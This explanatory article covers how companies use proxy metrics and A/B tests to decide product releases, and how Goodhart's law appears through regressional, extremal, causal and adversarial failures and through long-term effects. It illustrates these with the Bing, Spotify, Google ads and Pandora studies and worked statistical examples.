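# How proxy metrics shape and distort software product decisions

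## How a metric decides what a software company releases

Software companies change their products constantly, and the large ones decide which changes to keep mainly by measuring what users do. Most of these measurements are short-term, such as clicks, sign-ups, purchases and minutes spent. But the company wants people to find the product useful enough to stay with it for years, which nobody can observe in a week. So it picks a *proxy metric*, a number that it can measure now and uses in place of a goal that it cannot. This often works well enough, but failures are hard to notice because the company has no measurement of the goal to check the proxy against.

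### One decision from start to finish

A hypothetical recipe app sells subscriptions, and its team wants subscribers to still be cooking from it a year from now. A designer proposes adding a row of three suggested dishes to the top of the home screen. The team cannot wait a year to find out whether the row helps, so it uses the number of recipes a user opens in two weeks as a proxy. The team reasons that people who open more recipes probably cook more.

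The team then runs an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their metrics. Here 100,000 users keep the old home screen (the control) and another 100,000 get the new one (the treatment). Random assignment makes the comparison fair because keen cooks and subscribers who rarely use the product end up in both groups in nearly equal proportions. Comparing people who use a feature with people who don't can instead be very misleading. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, gives the example of Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often. This happens because heavy users run into more crashes and also have more reason to stay.

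After two weeks the team opens its dashboard, an internal page that displays the results:

| Metric | Role | Old version | New version | Treatment effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe views per user | OEC | 4.00 | 4.12 | +0.12 | +0.08 to +0.16 |
| Cancellation rate | Guardrail (limit: +0.15 points) | 1.00% | 1.03% | +0.03 points | −0.06 to +0.12 |
| Home screen loading time | Guardrail (limit: +0.05 s) | 1.20 s | 1.21 s | +0.01 s | 0.00 to +0.02 s |
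| Active days per user | Core metric | 5.00 | 5.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 to +0.05 |

The *treatment effect* is the difference in an outcome that the new version causes. The team estimates it by subtracting 4.00 from 4.12, which gives 0.12 extra recipe views per user, a rise of 3%. Some of that could be luck, because two random groups never match exactly. If recipe views vary between users with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/100,000), or about 0.022. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, excludes zero, so the team treats the gain as real.

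Recipe views are the *overall evaluation criterion* (OEC) here, the single metric by which the team judges whether the test succeeded. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, an OEC must be measurable within the length of the test, and the company must believe that raising it causes progress on long-term goals. The test can confirm that the metric is measurable in that time, but not that raising it causes long-term progress.

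A *guardrail metric* is one that a change doesn't have to improve but must not worsen beyond a set limit. The last row of the table shows a *core metric*, one of the few company-wide numbers that leadership tracks. Core metrics usually measure how many people use the product, how often, and for how long. They often barely move in a single test, as in this example.

Suppose the team's rule is to ship a change if the whole interval for the OEC is above zero and no guardrail's interval extends past its limit. The new row passes. If the cancellation rate in the treatment group were 1.12% instead, the effect would be +0.12 points, with an interval of about +0.03 to +0.21. That interval extends past the limit of 0.15, so the team would keep the old screen even though recipe views rose by the same amount.

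After a release, the company may leave a small share of users, say 2%, on the old screen for another six months. This group, called a *holdout*, lets the company measure long-term effects. It comes closer to the original question than anything on the dashboard does, since no row of the table records whether anyone cooked. Users could have opened the same 0.12 more recipes because the suggestions tempted them, or because the suggestions were poor and it took four tries to find dinner.

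### Real rules, and how often companies apply them

Spotify's rule closely resembles the invented one. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, a team ships a change if a key metric improves and nothing else gets worse, and it aborts if metrics worsen. If nothing moves in a test large enough to detect an effect, the team can rework the idea, drop it, or ship it anyway if it only changes infrastructure. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, adds that Spotify's testing platform imposes guardrails on every experiment. Some are global, such as app stability and core engagement (recorded use of the product), and others are specific to the feature. When the main metric rises and a guardrail falls, Rydberg leaves the decision to people, who must ask how large the damage is and whether the guardrail is itself a proxy that might not matter.

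*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) came out of a daylong workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They agreed that, across the industry, test results are one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside judgments about drawbacks and benefits that the metrics leave out.

However, the volume of testing limits how much judgment each result can receive. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000, and Meta has spoken of hundreds of thousands. A company that runs 100,000 tests a year finishes about 270 a day, more than any executive can weigh on their merits, so the OEC and the guardrails presumably decide most cases unless someone objects. At Spotify, more than 58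 teams ran 520 experiments in a year on the mobile home screen alone.

The tests are also short. The workshop put the usual range at three days to three months, and a survey of 13 organizations that Sigerson and colleagues cite found that most tests last two weeks or less. Social media companies can sometimes finish in under a week because people open the apps daily, while travel sites have to wait for people to book trips. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or longer. But a typical test ends too soon to measure the outcomes that companies care about most, which they review by the quarter or the year. In the paper's standard problem, a company is testing a change to a ranking algorithm, the software that orders what users see. The company has seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits, and wants to know how many people will be using the product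 daily six months later.

### The case for testing over intuition

Software companies rely so heavily on two weeks of click data mostly because the alternative did worse. Before A/B tests, releases depended on what experienced people thought users would like, and experienced people turn out to be poor at guessing that.

The best-known case comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, an employee suggested in 2012 that Bing lengthen ad headlines by moving the first line of the ad's text into them. Staff gave the idea low priority among hundreds of others, and it sat in the backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because the code was easy to write. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an automatic alert for a possible bug, such as double billing. The change had in fact raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year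 in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. The effect held up when Bing repeated the test.

Wins of this size come along once every few years, according to the book, so average success rates are better evidence than a single case. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper that shares its main title with the textbook, report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. They also quote an experimenter at the lender Quicken Loans who, after five years of running tests, could guess the result about 33% of the time. Success rates are lower for products that teams have spent years refining. Kohavi (2022) lists rates of 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. At Spotify, the two divisions that run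 about 80% of the experiments have a win rate of about 12%.

Rydberg's report that 42% of experiments were rolled back fits the pattern, with two reservations. Rydberg first attributes the 42% to guardrails that detected harm, but later includes features that merely failed to improve their target metric. Spotify also sells the testing platform that the article promotes. Still, every one of those features had passed internal review. Rydberg argues that the problem grows as AI tools make software cheaper to build. If half of a team's features make the product worse, going from 10 features a quarter to 40 raises the number of harmful ones from five to 20. High building costs used to stop some weak ideas early, but that check is disappearing as costs fall.

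Testing corrects intuition, but a team that tests mostly bad ideas will still ship some of them, because some bad ideas look like winners by luck. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas truly work. If the tests catch 80% of those and wrongly pass 2.5% of the other 900, the team gets 80 real winners and about 22 false ones. Roughly 22% of the apparent winners are then false, which is the figure Kohavi gives for companies with a 10% success rate. At Microsoft's 33% success rate, the share is about 6%.

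Companies may soon be able to use AI forecasts as a third option between a hunch and a live test. In *Squoosh Bench* (Benomar, 2026), an AI model called UX-1 correctly forecast the outcomes of 267 of 318 past website tests, or 84%. Of the 126 new versions it favored, 118 (94%) had won. That is far better than the human record above, but new versions won 43% of the tests in this set. If UX-1 made errors at the same rates where only 10% of ideas succeed, about two-thirds of its favorites would be winners. UX-1 also forecasts the result of an A/B test, so its forecasts reflect any flaws in the metric that decided the test.

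The same qualification applies to the success rates, because an idea counts as a failure when it does not move its chosen metric. Some of those ideas may have helped users in ways the metric missed, and some of the successful ones may have helped nobody. There is strong evidence that experts cannot predict test results, but it does not establish that the tests were measuring the right thing.

### The Bing ranking bug

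Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report that a bug in a Bing experiment gave a group of users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Bing's top executives had set long-term goals that included its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. The bug improved both measures. People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, which added queries. The ads looked more relevant next to the bad results, so people clicked on them more, which added revenue. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices: revenue goes up for a while, and then customers go elsewhere. If short-term queries and revenue had tracked Bing's long-term goals, the company should have made its search results worse on purpose.

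Bing therefore needed a different OEC, and the authors found one by splitting the query count into its factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here is a stretch of activity that begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without one. The first factor, the number of users, is useless as a criterion in an A/B test because the experimenter fixes it for each group. Queries per session is ambiguous. It can rise because people are struggling, and it can fall because they found the answer quickly or because they gave up, so Bing should want it low only if users complete their tasks. The remaining factor, sessions per user, should rise when people are satisfied, because satisfied people come back.

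A hypothetical user who has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each produces 20 queries. If bad results push queries per session to 2.2, the total rises 10%, to 22. If the user later loses patience and returns for only 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19.8, below where it began. A short test that counts only queries may record the increase but end before the decline. A test judged on sessions per user at least measures the number that would drop.

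Sessions per user became a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion (OEC). The paper still allows teams to pursue revenue, provided that measures like sessions per user do not suffer. Completed tasks would have been a better measure, according to the paper, but there was no good way to identify them. Sessions per user is also very hard to move. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* reports that most Bing experiments had an effect on it close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25% across thousands of tests. A 2% improvement would be eight standard deviations from zero, so a team that saw one should look for a bug. Although sessions per user is a more faithful metric than clicks, most tests judged on it show no detectable effect, which gives teams under pressure to show progress a constant reason to go back to clicks.

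### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Bing's query count rose by accident when its search results got worse, and people noticed because the results were so bad. It is more worrying when a company works to raise such a number month after month through changes too small for anyone to notice. Economists and social scientists described this problem long before web search existed, and their versions of it are now known collectively as Goodhart's law.

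Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, was originally about money. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had until then tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

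The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about the auditing of universities. She was restating a version by Keith Hoskin from the year before. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it turns the tendency he described into a rule that leaves no room for a target that keeps working tolerably well.

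Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programs, independently reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell's law arguably came first. The law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Where officials judged the police by that share, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some that the burglar had not committed. These confessions raised the share of crimes recorded as solved but made the outcomes less just.

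Goodhart's remark concerns only the statistical relationship, so it leaves out that second kind of damage, which Bing risked. If Bing had released whatever raised its query count, the count would have become misleading and its search results would have become worse. None of the three writers explained in these formulations exactly how a measure and its goal diverge, and Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the name "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures.

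## Why a measure stops tracking its goal when people try to raise it

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A company can have regressional and extremal failures just by using a metric to choose among options. A causal failure requires someone to change the product in a way that moves the metric without advancing the goal, and an adversarial failure requires another party with its own aim. Several kinds often occur together. All four matter more as *optimization pressure* grows, that is, as people or algorithms search harder for ways to raise the metric.

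### Selecting for luck as well as quality

In a *regressional* failure, a company that chooses the options with the highest scores also chooses the ones that the metric overrates. Every score combines the goal with some error, and either can raise it, so the highest-scoring options have, on average, errors in their favor. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four failures, and unavoidable because no proxy metric is exact.

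Any A/B test is a software example, and a short calculation gives the size of the overstatement. Let V be the true treatment effect of a change and M the measured one, so that M = V + noise. Suppose that, across all the changes a company tests, V follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on zero with variance s². The noise follows another, also centered on zero and unrelated to V, with variance e². For normal variables, the best prediction of V from M is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is s², because noise unrelated to V adds nothing to it, and the variance of M is s² + e². The expected true effect among tests that measured a gain of m is therefore

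E[V | M = m] = m · s² / (s² + e²)

If s = e, quality and luck contribute equally to the score on average, so the fraction is one half and a measured gain of 1.0% implies an expected true gain of 0.5%. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true effects, the fraction is one fifth, and the same measured gain implies only 0.2%. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. Larger tests need less of it because they have less noise. In the second case, four times as many users would halve the noise and raise the expected true gain to 0.5%.

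Adding users to a test cannot remove the other error in a proxy metric, the gap between the metric and the goal. In the recipe app, some changes raise recipe views by more than they raise cooking. Let V now stand for the effect on cooking, in the same units as the effect on views, and let d² be the variance of the gap between the two effects. If the gap is also normal and unrelated to V, the fraction becomes s² / (s² + d² + e²). If all three variances are equal, a measured gain of 1.0% in views implies an expected gain of 0.33% in cooking. An infinitely large test would eliminate e² and raise the expected gain to 0.5%. The 95% interval on the dashboard reflects only e, so it can be very narrow even when the measured gain is twice the expected gain in cooking.

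### Why the best of many tests disappoints

The overstatement gets worse when a company runs many tests and reports the best one. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the highest one is too high on average, because options with good luck are more likely to come out on top. This is called the *winner's curse*. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas that have no effect, each with a standard error of 0.4%. The best of them will show a gain of about 1.0% on average, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average.

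Suppose the ideas do differ, and their true effects also have a standard deviation of 0.4%. The best measured result will average about 1.4%. The formula still applies, because it holds for any measured value regardless of how the team selected it, and it gives a true effect of about 0.7% for the winner. The best idea in the set has a true effect of about 1.0% on average. The team has therefore overstated its winner's effect by 0.7 points and lost 0.3 points by sometimes picking the wrong idea.

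*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two losses because they call for different remedies. If all the tests are equally noisy, shrinkage reduces every result by the same fraction and doesn't change the ranking, so the team should still release the top scorer but expect a smaller gain than the test showed. The overstatement matters when the decision depends on the size of the gain, for example when a feature is costly to maintain. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected estimate did best when the versions truly differed by a lot, because luck then seldom determines the winner.

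A recent case shows how large the exaggeration can be. Biswas, Abell and Chacko (2023) reported that rounding the corners of website elements raised clicks by 55% in a test with 919 visits. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of square and rounded buttons on three much larger websites with over 7 million users in total. The average gain from rounding was 0.21%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

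The shrinkage formula could have predicted most of that drop. With 919 visits, the standard error was roughly 26% of the original click rate. Kohavi and colleagues say gains in online tests are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. Even with a generous standard deviation of 2% for true effects, the formula gives an expected gain of 55% × 4 / (4 + 676), or about 0.3%.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tests the correction on a larger scale, using 167 experiments that Meta later repeated on new samples. It compares how closely different estimates from the first run matched the results of the second. The formula above, with one common value of s, reduced the average error by 12% compared with taking results at face value. A version that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%. So the face-value results were too extreme,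 but a correction based on a bell curve shrank some of the biggest winners too much.

### Beyond the range where anyone checked

An *extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. People learn that relationship from ordinary cases, and even if it fits those well, it can be badly wrong elsewhere.

Suppose a recipe app user who opens v recipes in two weeks cooks 0.8v − 0.02v² dinners from them. Most users open between two and six. Over that range the number of dinners rises from about 1.5 to 4.1, and the points lie so close to a straight line that an analyst would reasonably fit one. The line predicts 19 dinners for a user who opens 30 recipes, more than the 14 evenings in two weeks. The formula gives six, fewer than the eight it gives for a user who opens 20. Perhaps people who open 30 recipes are browsing because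 they can't settle on anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem "model insufficiency". The straight line leaves out the squared term, whose effect is too small to notice among most users.

They distinguish it from a change in regime, where a different process generates the extreme values. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the app, an account that opens 3,000 recipes probably belongs to a program copying the site. Enough data on ordinary users would reveal the squared term in the cooking formula, but could never reveal a process that operates only at the extremes.

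### The tails of the error

In both kinds of failure, how far a company can push its selection before it stops helping depends largely on the *tails* of the goal and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare very quickly, and a value more than six standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in a billion draws. A power-law distribution has heavy tails, so doubling a large value makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, such as eight, however large it already is.

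Suppose a change scores 6 on a metric, in units where the goal has a standard deviation of 1. The score could be 3 from the goal and 3 from the error, or 0 from the goal and 6 from the error. If both follow the same normal distribution, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are far more likely than one extremely unusual value. But if the goal stays normal and the density of the error falls only with the fourth power of its size, the split of 0 and 6 is more than five times as likely as the even one. For a score of 12, the split of 0 and 12 is about four million times as likely as 6 and 6, so the highest-scoring changes are ordinary ones with very large errors.

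El-Mhamdi and Hoang turned this idea into theorems in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They write the measure as the goal plus an error, keep only the share of options that score highest on the measure, and study how the goal changes as that share shrinks toward zero. They assume the error is unrelated to the goal, except in one worst-case result.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Result as selection gets stricter |
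|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though its correlation with the measure among top scorers fades very slowly to zero |
| Limited to a fixed range | Exponential (a moderately light tail) | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Limited to a fixed range | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of unselected options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation among top scorers approaches 1 |
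| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation among top scorers turns negative |

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), more selection still helps when the error has a lighter tail than the goal. As the error's tail grows heavier, further selection becomes useless (the *weak* form of Goodhart's law) and then harmful (the *strong* form). The paper adds that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so comparing tails is a well-supported guide but not yet a general theorem.

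The harmful case is less intuitive than the useless one. When errors follow a power law, the higher the threshold an error has passed, the further past it the error tends to be. An option with a poor goal value needs a larger error to reach the top group, so when it gets there, it tends to exceed the cutoff score by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor options. If the goal has a fixed range and the error is unrelated to it, though, the company loses only what selection had gained and does as well as it would by choosing at random.

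Selection can become harmful well before it is strict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that, for a goal in a fixed range and a power-law error, this can happen once the company keeps a smaller share of options than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, which most analysts would consider high, the threshold is nearly half of the options. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. However, in their example where the goal also follows a power law, the strong effect appears only when selection is stricter than about one in four million.

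El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually shift the user's tastes, and a measure that underestimates the shift. Across 100,000 candidate settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that maximized the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. This toy model shows that a measure can correlate well with a goal overall and still select an option far worse than the best one, though they do not present it as strong evidence about real products.

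Software companies seem to be in the favorable case for sampling noise. The noise in a large test is close to normal because it averages over many users, while true effects can have much heavier tails. Azevedo and colleagues found "extremely fat tails" in experiments at Bing, according to the abstract reproduced in *The inequality of A/B testing*. Heavy tails in the true effects would explain why Meta's estimates improved when the correction spared the extreme results, and they fit the occasional huge success such as Bing's longer ad headlines. But this concerns only how well a test measures the proxy. It is much harder to learn how heavy-tailed the gap between the proxy and the goal is, because a company would have to measure the goal.

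Heavy tails are also not the only route to harm, since the error may move against the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are unrelated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If both are normal, each extra point on the measure raises the expected goal by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

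When c = 0, this reduces to the shrinkage formula. The result is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, which is the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze. If the error varies more and moves strongly against the goal, it becomes negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the measure comes with a quarter-point loss on the goal. The Bing ranking bug had this structure because the bad results that failed users also raised the query count.

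### Raising likes without raising what they stood for

A *causal* failure occurs when somebody raises the metric in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. This can happen even at ordinary values of the metric. Two things often move together because they share a cause, and changing one of them directly then leaves the other where it was.

In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Spotify data scientist Schultzberg uses the service's Like button to illustrate how a measure stops tracking its goal. A user who likes a song probably intends to hear it again, so likes predict retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. A team that wants more likes might enlarge the button, move it somewhere prominent or animate it. Likes would then rise without users finding better music. Schultzberg also reports having seen real experiments in which a team raised a proxy by 20% but the long-term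 metric barely moved.

Suppose 40% of a music app's users like at least five songs a month, and 80% of them are still there a year later, compared with 60% of everyone else. Overall retention is 68%. The team then makes the like button bigger, which pushes another 10% of users past the five-song mark. If the button changes only how often these users like songs, 60% of them still stay, and overall retention remains at 68%. It would rise to 70% only if they started staying at the same rate as the other frequent likers. Retention among users with five or more likes falls from 80% to 76%, because the group now includes users who are less likely to stay. The change hasn't improved retention, and it has made likes a weaker predictor of who will stay.

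Enlarging the button would have raised retention if likes themselves caused people to stay, for instance because a library of saved songs gives them a reason to come back. Schultzberg's condition is that the change's effect on retention has to go through the proxy. The relationship must also hold at the new, higher number of likes. Somebody who has already liked hundreds of songs may gain nothing from liking another, which would be an extremal failure on top of the causal one. If the larger button led people to like songs they don't care for, the extra likes could even lower retention by filling their libraries with those songs, a reversal related to what statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

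This condition is hard to check from past data, because likes can show the same correlation with retention whether they cause it or merely accompany it. An experiment that enlarges the like button and measures retention can show whether that particular change worked, but the team has to wait for the result and so loses the speed that made the proxy attractive.

A better recommendation algorithm would also raise likes, because people would hear more songs they love, and in that case a 20% rise would be good news. The same rise in likes can therefore be strong evidence that one change helped and almost no evidence that another did. A company has to ask how each change it tests could have raised likes, instead of deciding once whether likes are a good proxy.

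### A second party with its own aim

In the failures described so far, the company misleads itself. An *adversarial* failure requires a second party that has a different goal and acts with the metric in mind. That party looks for errors that would otherwise occur by chance and produces them on purpose.

Social media feeds that rank posts by engagement are the standard software example. Engagement with a post reflects its value to readers plus every other reason to click, such as alarm or outrage. A publisher can therefore gain reach by causing enough alarm, even if the post has no value to readers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to medical misinformation, including false cures and advice against vaccines, which engagement-based algorithms readily amplify. The publisher only has to make the posts, since the platform's ranking then promotes them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, even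 weak selection by the publisher is enough to redirect the platform's much stronger selection. They connect the case to Campbell's law, because choosing the metric creates the incentive to corrupt it.

Sometimes an organization creates the conflicting aim itself by attaching a reward to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India in which the British authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and some people started breeding cobras to collect it.

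The second party can also be a colleague who breaks no rules and falsifies nothing. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models a company in which product teams receive credit for the measured effects of the features they launch, while the owner of the page that customers see cares about the true effects. If the owner takes measurements at face value, teams earn credit for luck, because they launch the features with lucky results and drop the rest. A team can therefore gain by dividing its users among more and noisier tests. With ten tests of worthless ideas and a standard error of 0.4%, the best result averages about 0.6%. If the team spreads the same users over 40 such tests, the standard error doubles and the best result averages about 1.7%. The incentive thus makes regressional failure much worse.

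Kessler shows that crediting teams with the shrunken estimate removes this reward for noise. In 2024, the owner of one part of Amazon's customer experience adopted such estimates. In five months after the change, compared with the same months a year earlier, the number of tests fell by about 15% and the noise in each by more than 30%, while the ratio of real variation to noise more than doubled. Launches fell by over half, yet Kessler estimates that the testing program became about 60% more valuable. The owner changed the launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain all of these changes. But another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring ran more tests over the same period, with little change in their quality.

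### Proxies that survive strong selection

These results show that Goodhart's law is a tendency that depends on conditions, some of which a company can influence. Strathern's popular wording is too strong even in the simplest model, where the goal and the error are unrelated and both normally distributed. Selection in that model eventually makes the measure almost useless for ranking the top candidates against each other, so in that sense it does cease to be a good measure. But it remains a good target, because the expected value of the goal keeps rising as long as the company keeps selecting. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of Goodhart's law.

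A proxy can keep tracking its goal even when people try hard to raise it, provided that its errors have light tails and don't tend to rise as the goal falls, that the changes that raise it work through whatever links it to the goal, and that nobody gains when the two diverge. Light-tailed error, at least, does occur in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for heavy tails in reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, they report that the scores were consistent with light-tailed error, but warn that future models may differ.

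Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will stop tracking its goal, because that would require measuring the goal the proxy replaces. Their argument is about general-purpose AI systems, whose developers cannot write down everything they want. It is weaker for a company whose goal is retention, which takes a long time to measure but can eventually be measured. Such a company can wait and compare short-term results with long-term ones for at least some of its changes.

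## When short-term results mislead about the long term

A team can measure exactly what it cares about, such as how many people use the product each day, and still reach the wrong conclusion, because a change may have a different effect in the second year than in the second week. This problem differs from that of the enlarged like button, which failed because likes were the wrong thing to raise. A few companies have compared early and late results by keeping the same users on the same version of a product for months or years.

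An early effect can have the wrong sign, which makes a harmful change look helpful or a helpful one look harmful. It can also have the right sign but the wrong size. Errors in size seem to be much more common, and they can be enough to change a decision.

### Why an effect changes with time

People try a new button because it is new, and many stop once they know what it does. This *novelty effect* makes early results too large. A *primacy effect* makes them too small, because people used to the old layout need time to adjust to the new one. Most of the experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe considered novelty effects common but disagreed about how much they matter. One platform throws away the first few days of data, while some participants thought novelty would rarely change a decision.

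Learning is slower because it takes repeated experience, so users may treat an unchanged product differently on day 90 than they did on day one. Someone who clicks on several useless ads may stop looking at ads, and someone whose notifications are always worth reading may start opening them more often.

An offer can also lead people to buy earlier than they otherwise would have, which economists call *pull-forward*. Say a company normally sells 100 subscriptions a week but sells 130 a week during a two-week offer. If 40 of the 60 extra buyers would have subscribed the following month anyway, the offer gained only 20 customers, though a test that ended with the offer would show a gain of 60.

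Users also rarely quit on the day a product gets worse. They open it a little less often, and perhaps cancel when a renewal comes up. If subscriptions renew every 30 days and the dates are evenly spread, only about 23% of subscribers reach a renewal date during a seven-day test, so the test misses most of the people who would cancel at renewal.

Short-term results can mislead even when users don't change, because the software may. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) lists "system learning" alongside novelty and user learning. A recommendation algorithm trains on the data it collects, so its suggestions may improve after a test ends. They may also get worse if the algorithm shows each user its best material first and then runs out. The mix of people in a test also changes over time. Nearly everyone who opens an app daily enters a one-week test, but most people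 who open it once a month do not, so the early average mainly reflects heavy users.

Novelty and pull-forward make an effect look larger in a short test, while learning and gradual departure usually hide part of it. A company therefore cannot correct every short test by the same factor.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Extra advertising brings in money immediately, while any annoyance builds up slowly, so advertising is a natural subject for long experiments. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search ads group measured *ad blindness*, a learned tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, *sightedness*.

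Running a test for longer did not isolate the effect of what users learned. If one group sees more ads for three months, the difference in clicks at the end combines the direct effect of the extra ads with the effect of whatever users have learned. The learned effect is often much smaller, and a change of season or an update elsewhere in the system can shift the direct effect by more than the entire learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove these disturbances with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

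Google first added a *post-period*, showing both groups the same ads after the treatment ended. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from their earlier experience. But this method gave no results until the treatment was over, which could take several months.

The second addition let the team track users' learning as it happened. Each day Google gave the treatment to a new random set of users, for that day only, and compared them with users who had been getting it all along. (Google identified users by browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.) Suppose the new users click on 10 of every 1,000 ads and the long-exposed users click on 9.5. The long-exposed users have then become 5% less willing to click. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so the season affects them equally.

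Across 10 changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a curve that was steep at first and then flattened. An exponential curve described it reasonably well. If an effect starts at zero and takes h days to reach half its final size, the share of it that has appeared after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h depends on the product and the metric. Workshop participants estimated a half-life of about a month for the effect of ranking changes on a social media platform's daily users. According to the formula, such an effect would reach 28% of its final size after two weeks and 88% after three months. A team that averages over the two weeks, as most dashboards do, would measure only about 15% of the final effect.

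*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more willing to click on ads after seeing or clicking relevant ones that led to good pages, and less willing after poor ones. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and O'Brien say benefited both users and the business.

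The team gives no revenue figures for that claim, and it was reporting on its own success. It does answer the technical objection that people whose browsers keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, which could create a false long-term effect. The measured effects grew with the dose, and ad quality predicted them, which would be odd if they came only from unusual cookies.

### Pandora's 21 months

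The internet radio service Pandora ran a simpler and much longer experiment. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, followed almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned 1% of its listeners to each of nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of 10% kept the existing schedule. Advertisers did not fill every slot, and the experiment covered only the mobile app, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour instead of the planned 3 to 12.

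In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time on Pandora by about 2.1%. The relationship was nearly linear, and the total number of ads mattered far more than how Pandora grouped them into breaks. The effect grew for a year and leveled off after 12 to 15 months, at about three times what a test of a month or two would have shown.

The form that the decline took helps to explain the delay. Goli and colleagues divide it into three parts:

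| What changed in the final month | Share of the lost listening time |
|---|---|
| Fewer hours on days when people listened | 18% |
| Fewer days of listening among people still active | 42% |
| Fewer people active at all | 40% |

The extra ads mostly made people less likely to start listening. They did little to make people stop once they had started, perhaps because a commute or a workout determined how long they listened. Goli and colleagues warn that the split between these two effects is approximate, because the listeners most sensitive to ads may have left early, leaving a more tolerant group. A separate analysis that followed the same listeners over time gave nearly the same result.

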